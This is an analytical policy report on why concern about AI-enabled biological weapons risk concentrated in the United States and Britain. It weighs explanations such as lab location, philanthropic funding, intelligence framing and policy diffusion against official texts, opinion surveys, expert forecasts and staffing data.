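# Why concern about AI-enabled biological risk concentrated in the United States and Britain

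## The claim and four explanations for it

AI-enabled biological risk is the risk that AI systems help someone make, improve or use a biological weapon, meaning a virus, bacterium or toxin released to cause illness or death. States and terrorist groups pursued such weapons long before AI, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits them. Concern about AI's role became a matter of public policy only in 2023. Since then, governments, companies and research institutes in the United States and Britain have done the most to act on it.

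That lead has several possible explanations, and they have different implications for other governments. If the American and British governments had better evidence, other governments have reason to catch up. If one grant-maker or a few intelligence officials set the agenda, other governments have reason to check the claim for themselves first, although a concern that started with a few people can still be correct.

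### Two routes to a weapon

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the Oxford researcher Sandbrink distinguished large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, from what the field calls biological design tools. Much later writing follows this distinction. This report uses the broader term "biological AI tool" for a specialised model trained on biological data, for instance to design proteins. Language models would mainly widen access, so that more people could attempt what only a few can do now. Biological AI tools would mainly raise the ceiling of harm, so that people who are already capable could make worse weapons. Together, they would put those worse weapons within reach of more people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which grew out of a meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington,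 calls these two dangers "diffusion" and "amplification".

Sandbrink illustrates wider access with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make biological weapons and failed. One hypothesis is that its lead scientist, Seiichi Endo, did not understand the difference between the bacterium that causes botulism and the toxin it produces. ChatGPT could explain that difference in June 2023. Endo also failed to produce a dangerous form of anthrax, even though he had the relevant written protocols, probably for a different reason.

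That ingredient is tacit knowledge, laboratory skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the feel of a pipette, and a chatbot can do little to supply it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that nobody has written down but somebody could. "Communal" knowledge arises where several specialisms meet. An AI assistant might supply much of the weak and communal kinds, and laboratory robots might eventually reduce the need for the somatic kind.

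One of the main disputes in the field is how high this barrier is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that other analysts overstate it, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can succeed at difficult bench work. But that work was chemistry, and some of the experts at the Washington meeting said the variability of biological experiments was a reason not to generalise quickly.

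Biological AI tools raise different questions, because the people best placed to use them are already skilled. Some biologists hypothesise that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing often, and Sandbrink fears that design tools could help someone escape it. States might also find biological weapons more attractive if AI made them more predictable. The United States never put the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s into its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of these genomes worked in the laboratory. It also reports finding no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that experimenters then built and confirmed.

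The two kinds of system also differ in where they come from. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 biological AI tools across 76 countries, whereas Sandbrink noted that only a small number of companies could afford to train the leading general-purpose models. If governments worried chiefly about biological AI tools, the concern would probably be fairly widespread. Its concentration in two countries makes more sense if language models prompted it. The two kinds of system are becoming less separate, however. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose AI agents can now operate the specialised tools on a user's behalf.

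### Uplift

Almost every argument about the size of the risk depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with other available resources, such as web search. This comparison with a baseline makes uplift measurable. Chan and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean the ability of AI to do research tasks faster and with less human expertise.

Suppose that 200 people without laboratory training attempt the same task. One hundred of them may use only web search, and 10 succeed. The other hundred also have a language model, and 15 succeed. The uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. A careful researcher would therefore report no statistically significant uplift, which readers often mistake for the stronger claim that there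 was no uplift.

Making a weapon also takes more than one step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 people in 100 can draw up a sound plan without AI and 80 can with it, but only 5 have the laboratory skill to carry it out, with or without AI. If the two abilities are unrelated, AI raises the expected number of people who have both from one to four. But if all five skilled people were already among the 20 who could plan without AI, the number stays at five. Two analysts can therefore accept the same measurement of AI's effect on planning and still disagree about the danger. This matters in practice because trials so far have found larger gains on digital tasks than in laboratory work.

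Researchers cannot measure the risk directly, because testing real weapons work could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. They use harmless substitute tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and governments classify much of the other work. A government with access to classified results may be reacting to evidence that other governments have never seen.

### What "concern" can mean

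A country can show concern about a risk in at least five ways, which need not occur together. Its public may worry, its experts may rate the risk highly, its officials may write about it, someone may spend money on it, or its legislature may pass binding rules.

Public worry is the easiest kind of concern to find figures for and probably the least informative. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. Pew did not list Britain among the most worried countries. The question was also about AI in daily life, and it did not separate fear of losing a job from fear of a plague. Expert surveys are more relevant but still not specific enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial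 Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international experts for their three greatest concerns over the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, at 26.8%, but that category does not separate biology from hacking.

In official speeches, the United States is among the countries most worried about AI-enabled biological risk, but its laws reflect much less concern. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes Vice President Kamala Harris's warning that AI-enabled bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity". According to Harvard's Belfer Center, American frameworks for synthesis screening, the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders and customers, improve practice in federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier.

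### The explanations and their predictions

Location is the simplest explanation. Only a few companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three that released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after biological risk assessments. The three are OpenAI and Anthropic, both headquartered in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind, headquartered in London. A government with such a company nearby can test its models, recruit its staff and hear its warnings early.

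The second explanation is money. Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a major funder of both biosecurity and AI policy work. It acknowledges that philanthropic funding for AI safety is concentrated in itself and its partner Good Ventures, and adds that other donors could correct its blind spots. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues more broadly that people interested in both effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar) and threats to human survival have formed one community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. Grants could have produced concern by paying people to write about the risk, but they could equally have followed concern that already existed, so the order of events matters.

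Intelligence agencies may have supplied the threat framing, meaning who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and how urgent the danger is. Officials who spent years on the Soviet weapons programme, and then on the anthrax letters of 2001, have good reason to ask whether any new technology could help someone poison people. Officials in other countries may tend to ask different questions. The Federation of American Scientists lists four prominent ways of talking about AI, as an arms race, as killer robots, as the end of work and as an economic gold rush. A government could adopt all four without considering biological risk.

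Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's policy choices change the choices of others. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, put it in a small model. A government replaces policy *i* with policy *j* when

*nU<sub>j</sub> − mU<sub>i</sub> > C/p*

Here *U* is the payoff of each policy, in votes and in closeness to what the government wants; *n* and *m* are the effectiveness of the new and old policies; *C* is the cost of switching; and *p* is the chance that the reform succeeds. Diffusion occurs when someone else's decision changes these values. A British testing institute that appears to work raises *n* for a minister in another country. Praise from allies for joining raises *U<sub>j</sub>*, even for a minister with no view about biology. The AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is an obvious channel for both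 effects. Diffusion can explain how concern spread and why some countries lag, but not how it began, so one of the other explanations is also needed.

Finally, governments elsewhere may have considered the claim and found it weak. That would be a reasonable position, since some experts hold that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still stop most novices. But outsiders cannot always tell a sceptical government from an inattentive one. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, assessed 141 countries of the Global South and found that 27% had a national AI strategy and that none of those strategies addressed biosecurity. Most of the remaining 73% may never have considered the question, so their silence should not be taken as a judgement about language models.

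| Explanation | What should be true if it matters | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Location of frontier labs | France, Canada and China grow more concerned as their own companies advance | Their companies advance and official attention stays flat |
| Money | Concern follows grants in time and place | Concern comes before the grants, or is as strong where there were none |
| Intelligence framing | Concern predates language models and is strong in close intelligence allies | Allies with the same intelligence show little interest |
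| Policy diffusion | Other governments follow late and in borrowed wording | They act at the same time, or in terms of their own |
| Informed scepticism | Other governments examined the claim and rejected it | No record of any examination |

Some of these predictions are harder to meet than others. American worry about biological weapons certainly predates language models, so the intelligence explanation passes the first half of its test almost automatically. The second half, which concerns the behaviour of allies, is harder to pass. Late adoption is also weak evidence of diffusion, and borrowed wording is stronger evidence. Braun and Gilardi call it "spurious diffusion" when governments reach similar policies independently because they face the same pressure, and this could explain late adoption because every government faces the same chatbots.

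### Few countries, overlapping causes

Even a full set of results would leave the causal question partly open. Comparisons of countries must generalise from relatively few cases, a basic difficulty that Lijphart identified in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method* (1971). Collier's *The Comparative Method* (1993) describes the result as more rival explanations than cases to observe. Here, there are five candidate explanations and two countries at the top of the scale, and the two are alike in most relevant ways. Both have a frontier lab and institutes that work on biosecurity, and their intelligence services have cooperated closely for decades.

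Collier lists three remedies from Lijphart: adding cases, reducing the number of explanations, and choosing countries that match on most things but differ on the one that matters. The third is the most useful here. Australia and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain and Canada but have no frontier lab, so strong concern there would support intelligence framing over location as the explanation. China has capable AI companies but is not in an intelligence alliance with the United States, so growing concern there would support location. Canada has an AI industry and belongs to the alliance, so it is less useful for distinguishing between the two explanations.

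These cases are not independent either. If Australia acts because Britain did, the two are closer to one observation than two, which statisticians call Galton's problem. The causes also overlap, even within one document. Sandbrink's article came out of a British university and dealt largely with American companies' products, and Open Philanthropy paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research, as the article acknowledges. Supporters of the location explanation and supporters of the money explanation could both rightly cite it, since companies, grants and official habits may each have contributed.

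Dates help somewhat, because observing one country over several years allows more than one comparison, such as before and after a grant or before and after a company's first strong model. Even so, a country that breaks the expected pattern can raise doubts about a theory without refuting it. If Chinese companies trained excellent models for years while Chinese officials remained calm about biology, the location explanation would be weaker, but we would still want to know whether those officials had been told anything alarming.

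## How large the gap is in official documents and opinion surveys

A gap exists, but its size depends heavily on the measure. The American and British publics are not unusually afraid of biological weapons. Several other governments address AI-enabled biological risk in official documents, and the European Union does so in a binding law. The United States and Britain are more unusual in the public bodies and specialist staff they have assigned to the problem, though the American government has lost many of those specialists since 2025.

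### A count of 141 countries

NTI, whose comparison covers the most countries, found that 27% of 141 Global South countries (about 38) had a national AI strategy and that none of those strategies addressed biosecurity. It found the same omission in the African Union's draft policy and in the AI governance guide from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.

The study's summary is undated, but it recommends the AI Action Summit in France, held in February 2025, as a forum to join, so the count probably dates from the months before. The summary also doesn't explain how NTI chose the countries, what qualified as a strategy, or how much text about biology would have been enough.

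The 27% is almost certainly out of date. Kenya launched its strategy on 27 March 2025, according to *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*, a page from BMZ Digital.Global, the German development ministry's digital programme. *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, from CIPIT, a research centre in Nairobi, counts Kenya as the 16th African country to have one. Onunwa and Shehu (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, reviewed twenty African countries as of October 2025 and found that more than half had published or drafted a strategy. Their rubric scores matters such as funding, law and monitoring, so it can update the 27% but not the zero. None of these counts covered biosecurity, and a single later strategy with a passage on it would overturn the zero.

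Even if the zero still holds, it is weaker evidence of a gap than it appears. NTI gives no matching percentage for the Global North, and it describes the strategies there as thin on biosecurity too. Those that mention the subject mostly discuss reporting requirements and plans to assess risks. The African review also found that only a fraction of the governments had attached budgets, laws or monitoring to their strategies, and a government that has not yet funded its AI policy is unlikely to have a position on biological risk.

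Governments can also express concern outside their national strategies. Kenya and Nigeria both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which governments said they were especially concerned about advanced AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Counting only strategies would miss this, although both governments have done less since than their signatures suggest.

### What seven governments have put in writing

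The fullest American statement was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required developers to report to the government on very large AI models. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it set the reporting threshold a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations instead of 10<sup>26</sup>. It also directed agencies to make synthesis screening a condition of federal research funding and commissioned studies of how AI might raise or reduce biological risk.

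President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The reporting duty disappeared, but the screening condition returned within months. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, explains that Trump's own Executive Order 14292 renewed the condition on federal funding and provided for its enforcement. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 repeated both elements and said that enforcement should replace voluntary attestation. It also proposed that DNA suppliers share data about suspicious customers. At present, a buyer can split a dangerous sequence into fragments and order them from different companies, none of which sees the whole. The plan also assigned CAISI, the renamed American AI safety institute, to test frontier models for national security risks together with agencies that have expertise in biology.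 The guide's account of which provisions carried over is more useful than its approval of them, since the center had already recommended several of these measures.

The AI Action Plan warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens and other biomolecules", a sentence that would have fitted in a Biden document. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes a 12-page policy on life-sciences research issued a year later. The policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. It is much milder on AI. The White House science office will convene agencies to monitor developments, but the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" takes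 part. The ban applies if the researchers then plan to make the agent in a laboratory and the work meets the definition of dangerous research.

British policy has had fewer reversals. The Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 set out how the country would prepare for outbreaks, accidents and attacks up to 2030, and treated AI as one of several technologies that could change those risks. In November 2023 the government founded an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models, and included chemical and biological misuse in its work. In October 2024 the government published guidance asking DNA suppliers to check orders and customers. Ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and listed the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons among the risks it would study. None of these steps placed legal duties on AI companies.

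The relevant texts from elsewhere are less well known. The EU's AI Act of 2024 obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its preamble gives lower barriers to biological weapons as an example, and a voluntary code of practice adds detail. On the day Biden signed the American order, the G7 countries, chaired by Japan, agreed a code of conduct for AI developers that contains a similar warning. China's cybersecurity standards body issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. India published AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025.

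| Government | Main text | On AI and biological weapons | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Reports on large models, synthesis screening, studies of the risk | Bound agencies and, through reporting, developers; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| United States | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Warns of new routes to pathogens; proposes screening and model tests | A plan, which agencies must turn into rules |
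| United States | Life-sciences policy, July 2026 | Sets up a group to monitor AI and biology | Condition of federal funding |
| Britain | Biological Security Strategy, June 2023 | AI is one of several technologies that could change the risk | None |
| Britain | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Checks on DNA orders and customers | Voluntary |
| EU | AI Act, 2024 | Lower barriers to weapons are an example of systemic risk | Binding on developers of the most capable models |
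| France | EU AI Act; G7 code of conduct | As for the EU and Japan | Binding through the EU |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | AI could help non-experts make biological weapons | Guidance |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Malicious use and national security, in general terms | Voluntary |
| Japan | G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | AI could lower barriers to biological weapons | Voluntary |

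The EU's rules have more legal force than those of the American federal government or Britain. American states have narrowed that difference. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including AI help with biological weapons. Still, a reader would not guess from the table alone that concern was concentrated in Washington and London.

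The Chinese and European texts are also evidence against informed scepticism, the idea that other governments examined the claim and rejected it, because officials in Beijing and Brussels described the risk as real. They may have copied a standard list of dangers without believing every item on it, but that would be inattention rather than considered rejection. India's general wording is compatible with either inattention or rejection.

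The number of texts is also a poor measure of their quality. *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a short paper from a weekend research competition, compared 14 American and 4 British policy instruments with the AI models used to engineer proteins. It found that governance in both countries was fragmented and mostly covered stages after design, such as ordering DNA. The paper is slight and covers only these two countries, but its finding is consistent with the July 2026 policy, which barely addresses computational design.

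### American money and staff

The American texts have changed little since 2023, but the government's capacity to act on them has fallen. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. They coordinated the many agencies handling biological hazards and gave scientific advice to senior officials. The team shrank after Trump returned to office, and three former officials told the reporters that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

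The replacements were a small, changing group. The same former officials said they included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time researcher from Rand, two CIA employees with little background in the field and an Air Force doctor. The administration also emptied the White House pandemic office and closed the National Security Council's health security unit. It revived the pandemic office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. Reorganisations broke up the parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that handled biological threats.

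The missing staff may help to explain the delay to a revised framework for synthesis screening. Trump's order of May 2025 called for the framework by that August. More than a year after the deadline, officials had not published it, although screening was the measure that both administrations' texts had endorsed.

Spending has fallen much less than staffing. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank on security policy, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in Trump's first year, with further cuts proposed. It concluded in a separate analysis of the latest budget request that the administration's funding proposals did not match its rhetoric. These totals are at best a rough guide to work on AI, because no single agency is responsible for biosecurity, which also includes laboratory security and parts of public health and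 diplomacy. A budget can therefore fall without any change in work on AI, or hold steady while that work stops.

The account of the staffing cuts depends on a few former officials who spoke anonymously, and people who have lost influence may overstate how much the government lost by losing them. All of them had worked for Biden, but most had also worked for Trump, and a White House official who replied to The Philadelphia Inquirer did not address the questions about staff. The official called the Biden-era screening policy inadequate, despite the number of people who had worked on it, and said that new policy had been in development for over a year.

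There were signs of recovery by August 2026. OpenAI had held a series of briefings on biological risk with the White House and half a dozen agencies, and Politico had reported a new White House initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. That spring, the administration had already become more willing to oversee unreleased models, but because of their ability to break into computer networks rather than biological risk.

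If permanent security agencies had sustained the concern by themselves, a change of president should have mattered less than it did, particularly inside the intelligence director's own office. The company briefings fit the location explanation better, because OpenAI could raise the subject again with officials whose own specialists had left. One change of administration is weak evidence for either point.

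### What the public fears

If American and British voters were unusually afraid of biological weapons, that would largely explain their governments' attention. The best comparison available is the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2025* (2025). In November 2024 its pollsters surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries: the G7 members, Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Respondents assessed 33 risks, including "use of biological weapons by an aggressor" and, separately, autonomous robots and AI, but were not asked about the two together.

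China stood out. Its respondents placed biological weapons second, behind the United States and ahead of nuclear weapons, and in no other country did biological weapons appear among the top risks. A reader could easily conclude that the Chinese public is the most frightened of biological attack. The way the pollsters build the scores shows why that would be a mistake. For each risk they take the average answer to five questions, put each average on a scale from 0 to 10, and combine them:

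*Index = 2 × (R + T + S + I + U)*

Here *R* is the overall risk to the country, *T* is whether it will grow over the next year, *S* is how severe the damage would be, *I* is how soon it might happen, and *U* is how unprepared the country is. Multiplying by two turns a total out of 50 into a score out of 100. The score can be compared between countries, unlike a rank, which only places a risk among the others in the same country.

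| Country | Highest-scoring risk | Scores for weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|
| China | United States, 42 | Biological 40, nuclear 39, chemical 39 |
| Canada | Extreme weather and Russia, 69 each | Nuclear and biological, between 52 and 56 |
| Italy | Extreme weather, 82 | Nuclear, biological and chemical, between 51 and 53 |
| Japan | Climate change, 73 | Nuclear, biological and chemical, between 57 and 61 |

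Biological weapons ranked second in China with a score of 40. In Italy they scored at least 51 but ranked far from the top, because Italians gave many other risks much higher scores. Chinese scores were low for every risk, so a small difference could move a risk several places.

Part of the difference may reflect confidence in the state. Only 8% of Chinese respondents felt that their country was unprepared for biological weapons, compared with about 49% of Italians. If the average Chinese answer on preparedness were three points more confident than the Italian one (an invented figure), that alone would lower the Chinese index by six points under the formula, roughly half of the distance between the two countries. The Munich Security Conference also urges caution about the Chinese results, because people in an autocracy may not feel free to answer honestly. Such reticence might lower the scores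 for domestic problems more than those for foreign attackers, which would move biological weapons up the ranking without any increase in fear of them.

The Chinese ranking has not been stable either. The South China Morning Post noted that the United States had been only third the year before. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026), based on interviews with 11,099 people in November 2025, shows that Chinese scores dropped across the board. Trade wars and a future pandemic took second and third place, and biological weapons fell from 40 to 28 or lower. The organisers had changed the answer scale for one of the five questions, which may account for some of the drop, although most British and American scores rose under the same change. A reassessment of language models probably did not cause such a large shift in Chinese opinion within a year. A more plausible reason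 for the original fear is that Chinese officials had spent several years accusing American military laboratories of dangerous biological work.

Americans and Britons did not stand out in earlier editions either. In an edition published after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index* found concern about weapons of mass destruction highest in Ukraine, Germany and Japan, and linked it to Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats. In the *Munich Security Index 2024* (2024), Indians gave biological weapons a score of 42, slightly higher than the Chinese score that attracted attention a year later. In the 2025 edition, Americans worried most about cyberattacks and Britons about Russia.

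AI and biological weapons have moved in opposite directions in the ranking. Across the G7, autonomous robots and AI rose 12 places between 2021 and 2025, while biological weapons fell seven. In Brazil, China, India and South Africa taken together, AI rose five places and biological weapons fell five. People in both groups became relatively more worried about AI, but evidently not because they expected it to help someone carry out a biological attack.

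Seismic surveyed 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland about the effects they expected from AI, and they expected the greatest benefit in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention". Respondents with high incomes were even more hopeful. The category is broad, and many respondents may have been thinking of faster vaccines for the next coronavirus rather than terrorists, so the answer does not show that they rejected the experts' warnings. But it suggests that the warnings had not reached most people in the sample, which included the two countries where experts had issued them most often.

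### What experts think, and where they live

Specialists take the danger much more seriously. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, published a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with unusually good records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That figure includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The experts' median estimate rose to 1.5% if a language model could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell to 0.4% if synthesis screening was also mandatory and the models had stronger safeguards.

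Most of the experts expected such a model only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 reached that level in April 2025, before the institute had published the results. If the experts meant their conditional answers, they should already have raised their estimate of the risk fivefold. But conditional forecasts are difficult, and a person who says "1.5% if this happens" may find other reasons not to worry once it does.

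A more basic limitation is that the survey's headline figures pool the whole panel, so they cannot show whether experts' answers differ by country. The institute also recruited people for their expertise, not to represent their countries.

Individual publications at least show that some experts elsewhere are concerned. RSIS's *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence Implications on Biological Security* (2025), from a Singapore school of international studies, examines the subject for Southeast Asia, the region whose official AI guide omitted it. Its first references include a United Nations page on the Biological Weapons Convention and a statement by NTI, so its view is not entirely independent. *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness*, from the Oslo-based vaccine funder CEPI, goes further. It describes governments and think tanks "from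 the US to the EU to Africa CDC" as exploring rules for responsible AI, and presents the reduction of biosecurity vulnerabilities as a global concern. But responsible use of AI in public health is a much wider subject than weapons, and CEPI has a reason to describe the interest as worldwide because it wants worldwide cooperation.

### The bias towards English

Searching in English tends to exaggerate the gap in all these comparisons. A researcher who does so will find American and British documents first, along with those of institutions such as RSIS that publish in English to reach an international audience. A memorandum in Bahasa Indonesia or a journal article in Chinese on the same topic is much less likely to turn up. When a search finds nothing from a country, relevant documents may still exist in another language.

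Translation causes a subtler error. English distinguishes biosafety (protection against accidents) from biosecurity (protection against theft and misuse). The Chinese term *shengwu anquan* covers both. In French, *biosécurité* often refers to disease control on farms, while specialists may call protection against misuse *sûreté biologique*. Someone who checks strategies for the nearest equivalent of "biosecurity" could therefore miss a passage about weapons or wrongly count one about poultry, depending on the language.

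The bias affects some kinds of evidence more than others. The EU publishes its laws in all its official languages, and the Chinese framework has an English version, so the table of official texts is probably fairly reliable for those two. The Munich pollsters used local firms and asked the same questions in each country. The bias is most likely to distort the counts of expert writing and the zero for the Global South, because that zero depends on dozens of documents containing no relevant passage. Researchers who read French, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese could measure the bias by following the same search instructions and comparing their results with the English ones. Until someone does that, it is a guess, though perhaps a good one, that fewer experts outside the United States and Britain worry about AI-enabled biological risk.

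### Publics, experts or institutions

The gap does not appear in public opinion. Neither the American nor the British public ranks biological weapons near the top of its concerns, and the Seismic respondents expected AI to help. Politicians in the two countries were not responding to popular demand when they took up the issue. Whether expert opinion differs by country is still unknown, because nobody has published a good comparison.

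The gap is clearest in institutions, especially in when governments set them up and how much money they gave them. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI safety institute, and within months the taskforce was testing models for chemical and biological misuse. France created its AI evaluation institute in January 2025 by linking existing bodies, without founding a new legal entity. The American safety institute dates from the months after Executive Order 14110, and it kept the task of testing for biological risk through a change of name and administration. The White House team of 30 was part of the same institutional growth.

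This kind of lead is easier to lose than a public mood or a statute, as the American cuts showed in less than a year. There is also less to explain, because a few hundred officials, advisers and researchers could have produced it. An explanation has to cover what reached those people between about 2022 and 2024, and why their counterparts in Paris, Tokyo or Delhi did not set up similar bodies as early.

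## Where the AI companies are

If the location of AI companies explains the concern, governments should be most worried where companies build the most capable language models, and other governments should become more worried as their own companies improve. The United States fits this explanation well, and Britain does too if Google DeepMind counts as a British company. China fits least well, because its models are second only to American ones but its leading developers have said much less about biological risk.

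### Language models and biological tools

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, combines results from many tests into a single index of general capability. By this measure, American organisations have developed every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and Britain, so Britain's place at the frontier depends on one subsidiary of an American company.

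Three organizations publish broader counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects for reasons such as record performance or high citation rates. Epoch AI also keeps a running total of large-scale models, those trained with a great deal of computing power. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counts research papers that apply AI to biology.

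| Measure | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1 |
| Large-scale models, running total in 2025 | 320 | 169 | 42 |
| Share of papers on AI and biology, 2019–2024 | 16% | 24% | 5% |

The two British model counts cover different periods, but much of the difference between them probably comes from Google DeepMind. Google released 12 notable models in 2025, and at most one of them can have been counted as British. South Korea had five notable models that year, and France and Canada had one each.

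Biological AI tools come from many more places. The most detailed attempt to rank them is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, by the research institute RAND Europe and a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team gathered 1,131 tools, picked out 367 that might have frontier capabilities, and chose 57 of those for close assessment. Developers in 24 countries made those 57 tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the team rated 13 of them "Red", meaning high concern. Over 60% of the Red tools are open source, so their developers cannot recall them.

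The United States ranks first and Britain third in the Index's scores for each country's contribution, according to *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. The paper does not name the second-place country, which is probably China. The United States and China together account for most of the 1,196 models covered in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Britain, Canada, Germany and Switzerland form a second group with far fewer models.

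Third place would give British officials some reason to worry about these tools, but it would not explain why they have done more than officials in China or in countries with a similar number of tools. The tools' developers rarely treat misuse as their problem. Only 1.4% of the specialised models in Epoch AI's database have documented safeguards, compared with 95% of frontier language models.

GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* suggests that the difference exists partly because self-regulation is less likely to work among research groups scattered across many jurisdictions. A minister can meet with the heads of four companies, but not with the heads of a thousand university laboratories.

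The companies have started to look at the specialised tools as well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by four American companies, published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief that focuses on tools that help with biological design or experimental planning, especially when AI agents operate them. If agents become the usual way to run such tools, the location of the language-model companies will also matter more for the risk from these tools.

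### From company tests to public policy

An AI company learns what its models can do before anyone else does, and it can test versions without safeguards. If the results are alarming, it can publish rules for its own conduct and brief officials, who then have a specific product to examine or regulate. Events in the United States since 2023 have roughly followed this order.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a prominent early warning to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he described six months of work with biosecurity experts. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and that the models of the time could supply part of it, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes his extrapolation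 that there was a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years. He called this a grave threat to national security and asked for compulsory safety tests before release.

Senators from both parties expressed alarm, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023). Three months later, Executive Order 14110 set a special reporting threshold for biological models. This sequence is consistent with concern concentrating where the AI companies are, but Amodei's testimony cannot have started the concern in Britain, because Britain's Biological Security Strategy had mentioned AI the month before he testified.

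The period covered by Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. By then Anthropic had decided it could no longer rule out its models giving serious help to people with basic scientific training, a weaker claim than the forecast. In June 2026 Amodei signed a letter that described the evidence on present-day threats as "genuinely mixed".

AI companies have written the concern into their safety frameworks, the published rules that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) noted that every framework from a frontier lab referred to biological risk, based on a collection that METR, an American evaluation group, had assembled by July 2025. Anthropic found the unanimity striking because language models are general-purpose and a company could have put many other security threats first.

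The unanimity is less impressive given when the frameworks appeared. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, counted at least 12 companies with frameworks published or announced, more than half of them from 2025. Many companies had promised to write one at the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, and those that wrote theirs later could copy earlier ones, so the 12 are not independent judgements about biology.

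The companies also agree more on which risks to track than on how dangerous they are. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists biology, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the three risks the main companies track. It criticises their thresholds as ad hoc and poorly justified, and points out that outsiders often cannot check whether a model has crossed one, because the tests are private.

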